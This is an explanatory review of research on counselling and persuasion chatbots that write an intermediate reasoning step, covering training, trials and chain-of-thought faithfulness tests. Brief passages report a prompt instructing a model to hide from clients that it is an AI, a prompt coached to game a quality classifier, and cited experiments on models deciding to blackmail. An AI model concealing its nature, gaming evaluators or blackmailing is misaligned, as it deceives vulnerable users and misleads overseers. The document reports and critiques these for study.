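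A useless thought could pass this test by luck, because GPT-4o rarely words two replies the same way and one of them has to come closer to the real counsellor's. A bigger concern is that the thought is written with hindsight. The prompt forbids previewing the reply, but hints can slip through. In one AnnoMI session, a client whose workplace has just banned smoking says he could quit but has never tried. The reverse-engineered thought plans a closed question, such as asking him to rate his readiness to quit as a number. Such a specific plan suggests that the real counsellor did something similar and that the thought gives it away.

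The results on the held-out test sessions also suggest that the thoughts contain hints about the counsellor's reply. GPT-4o used the same strategy as the real counsellor 91.3% of the time when given reverse-engineered thoughts, 25.3% when given none, and 44.0% when given thoughts from MIThinker, which has to write them without seeing the reply. The training examples are thus informed guesses about what could have led to each reply, and the counsellor may have been thinking something else.

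### Learning to write the thoughts

MIThinker itself is a version of Llama 3 with three billion parameters, which is small for a language model. In the first stage of training, supervised fine-tuning, it reads the dialogue *d* and learns to predict the reverse-engineered thought *z* one token at a time. Training adjusts the model to maximise

Σₖ log p(zₖ | d, z₁, …, zₖ₋₁),

where zₖ is the thought's *k*-th token. The real reply does not appear in this formula, so the model must learn to get to the thought from the dialogue alone.

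This stage teaches imitation, but a counsellor usually has several good options. Yang and colleagues therefore add a second stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own thoughts and receives a score for each. They use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of thoughts about the same moment, and training compares each thought's score, Rᵢ, with the rest of the group:

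Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Thoughts with a positive Aᵢ become more likely in future, and those with a negative Aᵢ become less likely. The score is the sum of three rewards:

R = R_format + R_align + R_reason.

The format reward is 1 if the thought contains all the required parts and 0 otherwise. The alignment reward is the share of six items on which the thought agrees with the reverse-engineered one:

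R_align = (1/6) × [m(strategy) + m(belief) + m(desire) + m(intention) + m(emotion) + m(trust)],

where each *m* is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. The reasonableness reward is

R_reason = σ(f(z)),

where *f* is the score that a separate model gives the thought, and σ squeezes this score into the range from 0 to 1. That separate model learned from general data about which pieces of reasoning people prefer.

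Suppose the reverse-engineered thought describes our smoker as contemplating change, torn, hesitating, sad and open, and gives a complex reflection as the best response. MIThinker's thought matches except that it labels the emotion pessimism and plans an open question. It scores 1 for format and 4/6, or about 0.67, for alignment. If the separate model's score is 1.0, reasonableness adds 0.73, for a total of 2.40 out of 3. An open question might have been just as good, but choosing it lowers the score by only a sixth of a point, so the scoring leaves some room for alternatives.

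None of the three rewards depends on the reply that follows or on how a client reacts to it. As the formula is written, the reasonableness reward does not depend on the conversation either. A thought that reads well but is wrong about the client could therefore earn most of that reward, so this part of the training favours thoughts that sound plausible.

Most of the measured improvement came from the first stage, supervised training. After that stage, GPT-4o matched the real counsellor's strategy 39.6% of the time, and reinforcement learning then added a few percentage points.

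### Handing the thought to another model

MIThinker writes only the counsellor's thoughts, and a larger model, such as GPT-4o or a 70-billion-parameter Llama, writes the reply. Yang and colleagues call the combination MindfulMI. PsyLLM has to do both tasks well. Separating them lets the small model specialise while the large one supplies the fluent language, and developers can replace the large model without retraining the small one.

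The larger model is instructed to write one to three casual sentences of under 150 characters in total, and never to let the client know it is an AI because "it will break their heart". Developers would have to remove the second instruction before offering the system to people who need to decide how far to trust it.

### Trained and prompted counsellors compared

Yang and colleagues compared the designs using the simulated clients from their CAMI study, in which a session succeeds if the client becomes more motivated to change. The table shows the share of 190 sessions that succeeded and the average time per turn.

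| Counsellor design | Success, Llama | Seconds, Llama | Success, GPT-4o | Seconds, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intermediate step | 30.5% | 2.0 | 31.5% | 1.6 |
| Generic chain of thought | 33.2% | 4.2 | 33.2% | 2.9 |
| Reasoning model (DeepSeek-R1, distilled) | 33.2% | 4.9 | not tested | not tested |
| DIIR | 35.2% | 9.8 | 34.7% | 6.8 |
| Chain-of-Strategy | 42.1% | 5.8 | 37.9% | 4.9 |
| MindfulMI | 49.5% | 5.3 | 46.8% | 4.8 |
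| CAMI | 51.1% | 47.3 | 53.1% | 32.8 |

General reasoning made little difference. A generic chain of thought gained five sessions out of 190 with Llama and three with GPT-4o, even though its prompt listed MI techniques that the plain prompt left out. The distilled reasoning model, which had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output, did no better. It is an early model of its type, and a current one might do better.

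MindfulMI's lead over the plain prompt is much clearer, at 36 sessions with Llama. Its lead over Chain-of-Strategy is 14 sessions, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in seven even if all the sessions were independent. They are not, because each of the 38 client profiles appears five times. GPT-4o shows a similar gap, which makes chance a less likely explanation. (The printed GPT-4o figure for MindfulMI may be slightly too high, since the results by topic add up to 45.8%.)

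With Llama, this lead came entirely from clients whose main motive was something other than health. On health topics, MindfulMI and Chain-of-Strategy tied at 60.0%, and CAMI was slightly ahead at 61.9%. On relationship topics, MindfulMI succeeded in 45.0% of sessions and Chain-of-Strategy in 22.5%. So choosing a strategy may be enough if our smoker is mainly worried about his lungs, but an account of what he wants seems to help if he is mainly worried about his marriage. The pattern is less clear with GPT-4o, where MindfulMI was also slightly ahead on health topics, with 59.0% against 54.3%.

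Two features of the test may favour MindfulMI. The simulated clients come from AnnoMI, and only 20 of its good sessions were outside the training set. If each of the 38 profiles comes from a different good session, at least 18 describe clients in MIThinker's training data, and the model may have learned what those clients cared about. The success rates for the plain prompt, DIIR, Chain-of-Strategy and CAMI also match those in the CAMI study to the decimal place. Yang and colleagues appear to have reused them. If so, the older designs may have been tested with an earlier version of the GPT-4o client.

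MindfulMI's advantage over CAMI is speed. With Llama, CAMI took about nine times as long per turn. Running some of CAMI's modules in parallel would cut its time to around 20 seconds, about four times as long as MindfulMI takes. But CAMI did better with GPT-4o, especially on relationship topics (70.0% against 45.0%). Yang and colleagues suggest combining CAMI's search for motives with MIThinker's faster generation of thoughts.

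### Does it counsel more like a person?

MindfulMI's most distinctive result is that it uses more reflective listening, as far as software can measure. With GPT-4o, it made 1.17 reflections per question, compared with 0.76 for CAMI, 0.32 for Chain-of-Strategy and 0.28 for the plain prompt. The human counsellors in AnnoMI's good sessions made 1.28. MindfulMI was the only design to pass the proficiency threshold of 1.0. One would hope for this result from a model that learned when human counsellors reflect and when they ask.

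Reinforcement learning helped here too, reducing the share of open questions from 82.3% to 72.1% and the share of complex reflections from 74.1% to 63.1%, closer to the human figures of about 52% and 51%. But the software that labelled the turns is only a little over 70% accurate on its developers' test data, so small differences are unreliable.

MindfulMI did less well on the global ratings. GPT-4o rated it 3.11 out of 5 for empathy and 3.17 for partnership, while good human sessions got 4.19 and 4.07. Yang and colleagues describe these scores as comparable, but a gap of about one point on a five-point scale is large. The plain prompt scored 2.94 for empathy, so the thoughts closed only a small part of the gap.

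### What experts thought of the thoughts

Yang and colleagues also recruited ten people with counselling or related backgrounds to judge thoughts written for 60 moments from counselling sessions. Three of them judged each thought. Each of the first five rows of the table shows the share of judgements in which they rated that row's part of the thought accurate. For strategy, they gave 1 for correct reasoning, 0 for neutral and −1 for incorrect, so 0.65 does not mean 65% correct.

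| Part of the thought | MIThinker | Reverse-engineered |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Desire | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Intention | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Emotion | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Trust | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Strategy (−1 to 1) | 0.65 | 0.70 |

None of the differences between the columns is significant, so MIThinker seems to interpret clients about as well as the much larger model that was given the counsellor's reply. But the experts rejected about a quarter of MIThinker's interpretations of what clients wanted or felt, and a similar share of the interpretations it was trained on.

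One such error occurs in the session about the workplace smoking ban, when the client mentions in passing that after work he gets a beer and smokes. MIThinker correctly writes that he is defending his smoking, but wrongly adds that he is asking whether he can get a beer. The misreading may do no harm if the reply ignores it, but it could mislead the counsellor in a conversation about both drinking and smoking.

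The experts also compared MIThinker's thoughts with others about the same moment. In one session, a client takes oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, partly to cope with her grandmother's death. The experts preferred MIThinker's thought, which focused on her grief, to the generic chain of thought, which focused on exploring the pros and cons of the drug. In another, a student couldn't afford cannabis and was worried about getting caught smoking it. The experts preferred the distilled reasoning model's thought because it left her to reach her own conclusions, whereas MIThinker's seemed to push her too quickly towards the preparation stage. That may be a side effect of building stages of change into the thoughts, since a model that labels a stage at every turn could start treating the next stage as the goal.

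### A four-part chain for emotional support

Other researchers trained models to reason about emotional support using ESConv, a set of 1,300 conversations in which crowd workers comfort one another. Each supporter's turn is already labelled with its strategy, so, as with AnnoMI, only the supporter's thoughts are missing. *CARE* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used DeepSeek-R1 to write these thoughts as a four-part chain: the person's situation (context), how they interpret it (cognition), how they feel as a result (emotion), and what the supporter should do (support plan). For our smoker, the chain might read: "He has one break a day. He thinks he'd lose it if he quit. He is anxious about that. Reflect his feelings."

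The researchers kept a chain only if its plan matched the real supporter's strategy. This left 8,186 of 12,759 turns for supervised training. They used the remaining, harder turns for reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the output had the right format, all four parts in order and the right strategy, and 0 otherwise. The model's agreement with the real supporter's strategy rose from 26.4% without chains to 28.6% with them, and to 30.3% after reinforcement learning.

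Leaving out the context, cognition or emotion part lowered this agreement by no more than 0.3 points, and leaving out the plan lowered it by 0.7. The small effect of the emotion part seems to conflict with ESCoT, where an account of the person's feelings mattered a good deal. But ESCoT's evidence came from human ratings of the replies, and a reply can be warmer without using a different strategy.

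Three annotators with psychology training preferred CARE's replies to those of the model without chains in 84% of comparisons. The worked example in the paper's figure is less convincing. The original supporter tells someone who has lost a job and feels like an outcast not to worry too much and to focus on finding work. The researchers criticise this for playing down the person's concern, but they praise CARE's almost identical reply for challenging a distorted belief. Either the figure contains a mistake or the praise depends more on the reasoning behind the reply than on what the person would read.

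The 2026 follow-up, Zhu, Dou and colleagues' *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations*, lets the model use several strategies in one turn, as human supporters do in about 18% of ESConv turns. The model either writes them all at once or adds them one by one until it decides to stop. Four large models wrote the reasoning chains this time, and the reward gives partial credit:

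reward = 1 − (edits needed to turn the predicted list of strategies into the real one) / (length of the longer list).

A model that only reflects gets 0.5 if the supporter reflected and then asked a question. The one-by-one version can earn an extra point for stopping at the right time.

The table shows how often the model chose exactly the same strategies as the human supporter, and how often it sufficiently relieved a simulated person's distress within ten turns. GPT-5 played the simulated person and judged the outcome.

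| Training | Exact match | Success |
|---|---|---|
| One strategy per turn | 25.2% | 13.8% |
| All at once | 23.6% | 17.7% |
| All at once, with reasoning | 29.7% | 32.3% |
| All at once, with reasoning and reinforcement learning | 30.0% | 34.6% |
| One by one | 25.0% | 16.2% |
| One by one, with reasoning | 29.6% | 26.2% |
| One by one, with reasoning and reinforcement learning | 33.5% | 40.0% |

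Training on reasoning chains added 10 to 15 points to the success rate, far more than allowing several strategies did. Part of this gain may come from extra data, because each reply appeared about four times in training with different reasoning. But in a separate test, chains from any one of the four large models alone still improved the exact match by 3 to 5 points, so the reasoning itself seems to help.

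The success rates call for more caution. GPT-5 did not succeed in any conversation when it took the supporter's role. It is hard to believe that GPT-5 is always a worse supporter than a fine-tuned model with eight billion parameters, so the test may reward something particular to ESConv's style. The human judges also preferred a different design from the one with the highest success rate. They ranked 50 conversations from each of three systems and put the all-at-once version first, with an average overall rank of 1.66, ahead of one by one (2.00) and one strategy per turn (2.34). The top two systems both had reasoning and reinforcement learning, so this ranking cannot show how much the reasoning contributed.

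### Looking up similar people

In *Think Thrice Before You Speak*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) get a similar kind of assessment without training the model. Their system, TTBYS, persuades people to do things such as buy a product or join a community activity. It can look up 1,564 "experiences" taken from 404 conversations, in which human annotators checked and corrected labels for what the listener wanted and believed and for the persuader's strategy.

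TTBYS is based on a theory in which beliefs lead to desires, desires to intentions, and intentions to actions. It works backwards from what the person says. Intentions proved difficult to infer, so a short summary of the conversation stands in for them, and the system then takes three steps:

1. **Desire:** it finds the five most similar experiences and combines their labels with the model's own guess about whether the person is unwilling, hesitant or willing.
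2. **Belief:** it shows the model relevant experiences as examples, and the model describes what the person believes.
3. **Strategy:** it finds ten experiences with similar summaries and beliefs, and again combines their labels with the model's guess.

In the first step, the system chooses the desire *d* with the highest value of

α × P_model(d) + (1 − α) × P_experience(d),

with α set to 0.5. Suppose the model gives our smoker a 60% chance of being hesitant and a 30% chance of being unwilling, but four of the five similar people were unwilling and one was hesitant. The combined scores are 0.40 for hesitant and 0.55 for unwilling, so the system treats him as unwilling. For strategies, the model's guess has a weight of only 0.3.

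The lookups raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 100 other conversations from 50.4% to 72.8% for desires, from 38.6% to 54.6% for beliefs and from 21.4% to 39.8% for strategies. Without lookups, GPT-5 got 71.6%, 21.8% and 22.8%, and Gemini 3 Pro did about as well.

The retrieved examples also teach the small model how the annotators label things, so this doesn't show that it understands people better than GPT-5 does. In one conversation, a man tells a friend that he appreciates her suggestion to study online privacy but isn't sure it is relevant to his job interview. The annotators labelled him unwilling, while GPT-5 and Gemini both said hesitant, which is at least as natural a reading. TTBYS matched the annotators' label because four of the five experiences it found were labelled "unwilling". GPT-5 might well have improved too if it had seen the same examples.

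In a more informative test, six volunteers each chose five topics and talked with TTBYS on Qwen3-8B, plain GPT-5, and GPT-5 using a chain of thought. Five linguistics students then compared the systems' replies. They judged TTBYS more persuasive than plain GPT-5 in 42.8% of comparisons and less persuasive in 26.3%. The margin over GPT-5 with a chain of thought was smaller (42.5% to 36.3%). But the students rated how persuasive the replies seemed, and the study did not measure whether the volunteers changed their minds.

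TTBYS also learned from persuaders who mostly argue. Less than 5% of their moves are questions, and the most common move, at 30%, is giving an opinion. TTBYS's advantage was smallest in conversations that called for empathy, which Ma and colleagues attribute to a lack of relevant experiences. With the same data, it would probably classify our smoker as unwilling and then give him another reason to quit. A store of annotated MI sessions could work better, but someone would first have to label what the clients wanted and believed.

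## Do these steps help real people change their minds or habits?

Suppose our smoker spends 20 minutes with one of these chatbots. Researchers can ask an MI expert whether the replies followed MI, ask the smoker whether he feels more willing to quit, and check a month later whether he has stopped smoking. Only stopping improves his health, and success on one measure doesn't guarantee success on the next. Experts and laypeople can also disagree about the replies. When GPT-4 followed a chosen strategy, MI experts thought its replies were better, while laypeople found them less empathetic.

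A chatbot that writes an intermediate step usually has other advantages over the chatbot it is compared with, such as fuller instructions or examples of good counselling. To show that the step caused an improvement, researchers need to test the same system with and without it.

### Replies that follow MI

Aimi is a coaching chatbot that uses a Llama model. At every turn, the model identifies which phase of motivational interviewing (MI) the conversation has reached (engaging, focusing, evoking or planning), writes a plan using techniques that suit that phase, and turns the plan into a reply. *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (2026) describes a test with 18 adults in Singapore. Each had three text conversations about exercise: one with Aimi, one with a human coach who had taken a short MI course, and one with an older scripted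 chatbot that offered ready-made answers to click.

An expert in motivational interviewing coded the transcripts. Aimi made a median of 0.84 reflections per question, compared with 0.62 for the coach and 0.25 for the scripted chatbot. The median share of change talk was 91% with Aimi, 73% with the coach and 67% with the scripted chatbot. Aimi's lead over the coach was significant for change talk but not for reflections.

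However, the researchers asked participants to play the part of a physically inactive person, although 12 of the 18 already met the guideline of 150 minutes of activity a week. Their change talk therefore shows how they thought such a person would respond. With the scripted chatbot, they could reply only by choosing buttons its designers had written.

Participants also rated how much each coach had motivated them. The median ratings were 3.88 out of 5 for Aimi, 3.50 for the human and 3.00 for the scripted chatbot, but these differences could easily be due to chance. The human was at a disadvantage because they took a median of 38 seconds to reply, compared with 5 for Aimi, and participants complained about the wait. Aimi's reflections raised its MI scores but annoyed some participants, one of whom said it "repeated my sentences all the time". Another participant complained that they had asked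 Aimi for a suggestion and got a question.

The researchers did not measure exercise or test Aimi without its written plan. Their results suggest that this type of chatbot can produce conversations similar to motivational interviewing, but not that the plan is the reason.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Augmented LLMs Achieve Therapist-Level Responses in Motivational Interviewing*, tested whether a customised chain-of-thought prompt improved GPT-4's replies in addiction counselling compared with a basic prompt. The study involved no live clients. They expanded the AnnoMI dataset from 133 dialogues to 598 by having GPT-4 write more, then trained a classifier to tell high-quality counselling from low-quality. They call the classifier's output "user-perceived quality", although no users rated the replies. The classifier predicted high quality for 38.5% of GPT-4's replies with the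 basic prompt and 46.8% with the customised one.

Besides asking for reasoning, the customised prompt told GPT-4 not to give advice without permission, to avoid words such as "need" and "must", and to mix simple and complex reflections. Huang and colleagues based these rules on an analysis of which features the classifier scored highly, so they were partly coaching GPT-4 to score well on it. One rule discouraged apostrophes, which the classifier associated with low quality. Apostrophe use fell by 0.73 standard deviations, the largest change they describe, while unrequested advice fell by 0.26.

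The statistics are also doubtful. The paper reports a chi-square value of 0.292 and a p-value of 0.002 for the improvement over the basic prompt, but that chi-square value corresponds to a p-value of about 0.59, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong. The "therapist-level" comparison is lenient too. The therapists' score of 52.7% seems to be the share of human turns labelled high-quality, and AnnoMI deliberately includes bad counselling.

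### People who say they are more willing to change

In *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?*, Bak, Quan and colleagues (2025) tested their chatbot with people who were undecided in real life about changing their diet. Participants had at least two concerns about what they ate, such as too much sugar or too few vegetables. They intended to adopt a healthy diet within six months but had no plans to do so within 30 days.

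The chatbot, CounselLLM, is a small Llama 3 model given instructions to act as a motivational interviewing (MI) counsellor, background material on MI and diet, and 20 excerpts from real counselling sessions. It doesn't write a separate step before it replies. The researchers recruited 26 people and give demographic details for 24. Each person talked for about ten minutes each with CounselLLM and ordinary Llama 3, in varied order. Before and after each conversation, participants rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to change their diet immediately.

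Ratings rose after both conversations, but significantly more after CounselLLM. Knowledge and beliefs about the risks barely changed, perhaps because participants already knew why they should eat better. In the last third of the conversations, coders counted 19 statements of commitment and no sustain talk from participants using CounselLLM, compared with 20 instances of sustain talk with ordinary Llama.

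This is encouraging evidence that a counselling style can increase stated willingness, but the researchers did not check what anyone ate afterwards. Participants also knew the study was about behaviour change, and researchers watched the conversations through a shared screen, so some of the increase may have been politeness. Ordinary Llama tended to write long, technical paragraphs, and an instruction to be brief might have narrowed the gap.

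Bak and colleagues' result also shows that a chatbot can raise stated willingness without a written step. Examples of real counselling may account for much of this effect. In an earlier test with 27 written scenarios, the researchers added CounselLLM's components one at a time. Adding the counselling examples raised the average number of times a reply invited people to imagine themselves with healthier habits from 0.37 to 1.52.

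### What parents did after talking to a chatbot

The largest of these studies, and the only one with a follow-up, is about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical and other cancers. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 1,297 parents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada whose children were old enough for the vaccine but, as far as the parents knew, had not had it.

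The researchers randomly assigned parents to one of four groups. Two groups talked for at least three minutes to GPT-4o, which had instructions to encourage vaccination. The default chatbot wrote in the model's usual style, and the conversational chatbot wrote no more than three sentences at a time. The third group spent at least three minutes reading about 600 words of government information, and the fourth received nothing. No group tested a reasoning step, so the trial can show only the chatbots' overall effect.

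Parents rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to vaccinate the child within a year. The average starting score was 27. The table shows how many points higher each group scored than the group that received nothing, after adjusting for starting scores. Differences in italics are not statistically significant.

| Group | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government information | 13.5 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
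| Default chatbot | 12.1 | *3.3* | *3.7* |
| Conversational chatbot | 8.4 | 3.8 | *3.0* |

The government information did about as well as the default chatbot at first and significantly better than the conversational one. At 45 days, it was the only approach with a significant effect, though the default chatbot only just missed significance (p = 0.053). The 45-day differences between the information and the chatbots could be due to chance, so they don't establish that a leaflet's effect lasts longer than a chatbot's. But nothing here suggests that a conversation works better than a good leaflet. Parents rated the default chatbot as more empathetic than the leaflet and spent over a minute longer with it, but it had no larger effect on their intentions.

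Parents in the chatbot groups were also more likely to drop out. About a fifth gave no rating straight afterwards, compared with about a tenth of those who received nothing. Many of the chatbot users who gave no rating had started the session without finishing it. Sehgal and colleagues estimated the missing answers statistically, but dropout also limits how many parents a chatbot can help.

None of the approaches significantly increased vaccination. Parents across the trial had reported 82 vaccinations by day 45. The odds of vaccination were 1.72 times as high with the default chatbot as with no message, but the 95% confidence interval (0.89 to 3.31) is compatible with anything from a slight reduction to a tripling of the odds. Forty-five days may also be too short for parents to arrange an appointment. Longer contact may achieve more. Sehgal and colleagues cite a trial in Chinese schools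 in which parents who could consult a language-model chatbot for two weeks were substantially more likely to book or obtain the vaccine than parents who received no intervention.

These results apply only loosely to MI, because the default chatbot wrote about 820 words per conversation while parents wrote about 63. A GPT model still rated the chatbots' adherence to MI as high, which is another reason to distrust automatic scores. Parents' intentions were lower after conversations with more personalised empathy and higher after conversations with more evidence. But reluctant parents may have prompted the chatbot to show more empathy, so this doesn't show that empathy backfires.

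### Persuading people without asking what they think

The researchers gave the HPV chatbots each parent's main reason for not vaccinating, taken from an earlier survey. A counsellor often lacks this information, and a chatbot normally has to discover it in conversation. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's reasoning model o3 could discover such information, and whether it needed to do so to persuade people.

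In their game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI models, the speed of their development and public trust in them, for nine facts in total. The target starts out knowing only five of them. With those five, it might prefer proposal C, while the persuader wants it to choose A. If it knew all nine, it would choose B. It will choose A only if it learns a particular two of the remaining four facts and not the other two.

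A persuader therefore has to know what the target knows and values. In the "revealed" condition, the persuader can see this information. In the "hidden" condition, it has to ask or infer. Guessing rarely works. If a persuader reveals *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, the chance of success is

P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the part in square brackets is the chance that both helpful facts then come up. P is highest at six facts, where it is only 7.5%.

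The researchers used three types of target. The first was a bot that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and changed its choice only in response to facts. The second was a person playing a role with assigned values, and the third was a person using their own values. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
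| Bot | Human | 29% | 22% |
| Bot | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Person with assigned values | Human | 34% | 35% |
| Person with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| Person with their own values | Human | 37% | 54% |
| Person with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |

o3 did very well at persuading the bot when it could see the bot's knowledge and values, but no better than guessing when it couldn't. Although o3 is a reasoning model, it didn't find out what it needed to know in the hidden condition, where human persuaders asked more questions than o3 (6.1 versus 4.7 per game) and revealed fewer facts (2.5 versus 5.3).

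This weakness hardly mattered with human targets. o3 persuaded about half of the role-players in the hidden condition while asking only 0.4 questions per game. Moore and colleagues calculated that the same facts would have persuaded the bot in just 2% of those games. Some people probably volunteered what they wanted, and some may have gone along with the persuader when the choice made no difference to them. Others may have responded to rhetoric.

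If a model can persuade people without working out what they think, a successful conversation doesn't prove that it understood them. A chatbot could write in its reasoning that the smoker is afraid of losing his break, then persuade him with arguments that work on most smokers. Its designers might credit the success to that insight, even though the model would have done just as well without it.

These results may not apply to health habits, because choosing a policy in a game is very different from giving up cigarettes. The researchers also excluded 182 of 413 games with role-players and 224 of 422 with people using their own values, because the target's first choice did not fit the values the researchers had assigned or inferred. They acknowledge that o3's failure against the bot could reflect poor planning or trouble with an unhelpful partner, not only a weak grasp of other minds. Newer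 models may also ask better questions than o3, which dates from April 2025.

### The case for writing the step down

Supporters of explicit reasoning can also cite these results. When o3 had access to the bot's knowledge and values, it did about three times as well as the human persuaders. It could use information about its target but was bad at getting it. An intermediate reasoning step could help it get that information. For our smoker, the step might read, "I don't know why he wants to stop. Ask before suggesting anything." PsyProbe already works a little like this, since it suggests questions about the gaps in its record of the person.

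This is a good reply, but the evidence for it is weaker with human targets. Among people using their own values, o3's success rate rose from 43% to 94% when it could see those values. But these figures come from 23 and 18 games, and the difference was not significant under looser rules for excluding games. Among role-players, the rise from 51% to 66% could be due to chance.

The revealed information also came from the game or from the target's survey answers. An intermediate step instead contains the model's guesses, which can be wrong, as MIThinker's sometimes were. The HPV chatbots had information about each parent's main objection, but they did no better than a leaflet that was the same for everyone in a country.

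A better argument for the step may be that the game does not test whether persuasion lasts. The target chooses only once, whereas a smoker who quits has to keep choosing not to smoke. Psychologists distinguish persuasion through careful thought about a message's content from persuasion through superficial cues, such as how much the speaker says. Moore and colleagues suggest that tailored arguments should work better on people who are thinking carefully. They have not tested this, but if they are right, understanding a smoker's reasons could matter more for whether he is still off cigarettes in six months than for what he says at the end of the chat.

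### What simulated clients miss

Recruiting real clients is slow, so researchers have mostly used simulated ones to test individual parts of these systems. For example, they ran CAMI with and without its topic search. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* gives a reason to be wary of such tests. It compares synthetic counselling dialogues with the human conversations in ESConv, tracking the client's distress from turn to turn.

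The synthetic clients often recovered by the end, sometimes too reliably. In ESConv, 67% of conversations ended with the client in a positive mood. In SimPsyDial, where one model plays the client and another the counsellor, 84% did. But the client's mood depended less on what the counsellor had just done. The researchers measured this dependence with conditional mutual information,

I(X; Y′ | Y),

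where *X* is the counsellor's move, *Y* is the client's current level of distress and *Y′* is the next level. It measures how much the move helps to predict the client's next state for someone who already knows the current one. With an adjustment for how far the conversation had progressed, it was 0.039 bits in ESConv and 0.007 bits in dialogues that GPT-4o wrote.

The researchers then told GPT-4o to make the client respond to each move, but the figure rose only to 0.013. Instructions about the overall course of the conversation worked better. Clients began to recover about 25% of the way through GPT-4o's original dialogues and 38% of the way through with the new instructions, closer to the 56% in ESConv. Three newer models also improved in the overall course of their dialogues, but not in how clients responded from turn to turn.

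An intermediate step should help the counsellor choose a better move for a particular client at a particular moment. A test can't detect that benefit if the simulated client recovers on schedule whatever the counsellor does. It may also make a poor counsellor look responsible for a recovery that would have happened anyway. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* did not cover the simulated clients in the CAMI and MIThinker studies, which may respond more to what the counsellor does because each has a designated motive for the counsellor to find. But finding one hidden motive is a much narrower skill than responding well to a real person.

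The comparison also has limits. Even in ESConv, 0.039 bits is small, so knowing a single move barely helps predict what the client will feel next. A language model labelled the emotions. ESConv also contains emotional support conversations, in which less distress is usually a good sign. In MI, though, our smoker might feel worse for a while as he admits what smoking is doing to him, and this could bring him closer to quitting.

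### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies tested the same model with and without the step on people undecided about a real habit and then followed up on their behaviour. Zeng and Nakano tested their system on people's real concerns with and without the written plan, but did not follow up on behaviour. Sehgal and colleagues did follow up, but their study included no such step.

Researchers could fill the gap by giving smokers the same model with the same MI instructions and examples, switching the written step on for a random half, and asking months later who had quit. The smokers would not see the step, so it could affect them only through the replies. The trial would need about 3,800 people in each group, compared with about 324 in the HPV trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the quit rate from 10% without the step to 12% with it.

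## How can one tell whether a stated step produced the reply?

A trial of that kind would show only whether writing a step helps smokers on average. A supervisor who reads "reflect his need for a break" above a chatbot's message wants to know whether that step produced that message. Reading the step closely will tell her only whether it is plausible. Most of the available tests instead change something and look at what happens to the output.

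### Swapping one step for another

The reply *r* is a draw from p(r | d, z), where *d* is the dialogue and *z* is the step. The step has a causal effect if replacing it with a different step, *z′*, while leaving the dialogue alone, changes the probabilities of the possible replies:

p(r | d, z) ≠ p(r | d, z′).

Suppose a researcher replaces the stated step "reflect his need for a break" with "give information on lung damage", has a model write many replies to the smoker under each step, and sorts the replies by type. The table gives invented results for two reply writers.

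| Type of reply | Writer A, "reflect" | Writer A, "lung damage" | Writer B, "reflect" | Writer B, "lung damage" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects his need for a break | 70% | 10% | 60% | 55% |
| Gives information on his lungs | 5% | 75% | 10% | 15% |
| Anything else | 25% | 15% | 30% | 30% |

A simple measure of the effect is half the sum of the absolute differences,

Δ = ½ Σ |p(r | d, z) − p(r | d, z′)|,

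which is 0.70 for writer A and 0.05 for writer B. Writer B produces much the same replies whatever the step says.

One reply under each step would not show this, because a model may choose a different move the second time even if nothing has changed. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that causal claims about reasoning need many samples, and in their main experiments they generate 100 continuations from each point they study. Even 100 would be too few for writer B, because detecting a drop from 60% to 55% with 80% probability takes about 1,500 replies under each step.

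A large effect shows that the text shaped the reply, but not that every part of it did. The effect may have come entirely from the plan to reflect, and not from the motive written beside it. To find out, the researcher would have to change the motive and keep the plan the same.

### Deleting or corrupting the step

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced four tests that researchers still use. They applied them to multiple-choice questions, but each has a counselling equivalent:

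- Cut the reasoning short. If the model would already write the same reply after "He already accepts that he should stop", the later sentences made no difference.
- Add a mistake. The researcher writes that the man smokes to keep his weight down, lets the model continue the step from there, and checks whether the reply mentions weight.
- Paraphrase. If rewording the step changes the reply, the model may be using something in the phrasing that a human reader would miss.
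- Replace the reasoning with dots. If the dots help as much as the reasoning did, the benefit comes from extra computation and not from what the step says.

A change in the reply is easier to interpret than no change. If the reply stays the same after the researcher deletes the step, the model may have been ignoring the step. But it may also have reached the same plan directly from the dialogue, in which case the step was accurate but the model didn't need to write it down. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning can be faithful even when the model has settled on its answer beforehand. Deletion therefore tests whether the written step was necessary, not whether it was accurate.

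One way to test a step is to change the model instead of the text. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses a method from Tutek and colleagues that trains a model to forget the information in one reasoning step, then checks whether the model's answer changes when it writes no reasoning. This suits facts that the model learned in training, such as how nicotine affects the body. It is less suitable for the smoker's break, because the model knows about that only from what he has just said.

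Clumsy edits to a model's reasoning can also hide its real effect on the reply. Macar and colleagues studied scenarios in which a model decides whether to blackmail someone, and inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into its reasoning. Handwritten sentences barely affected the decision, but sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail. The handwritten sentences may have had little effect because they didn't fit the surrounding text.

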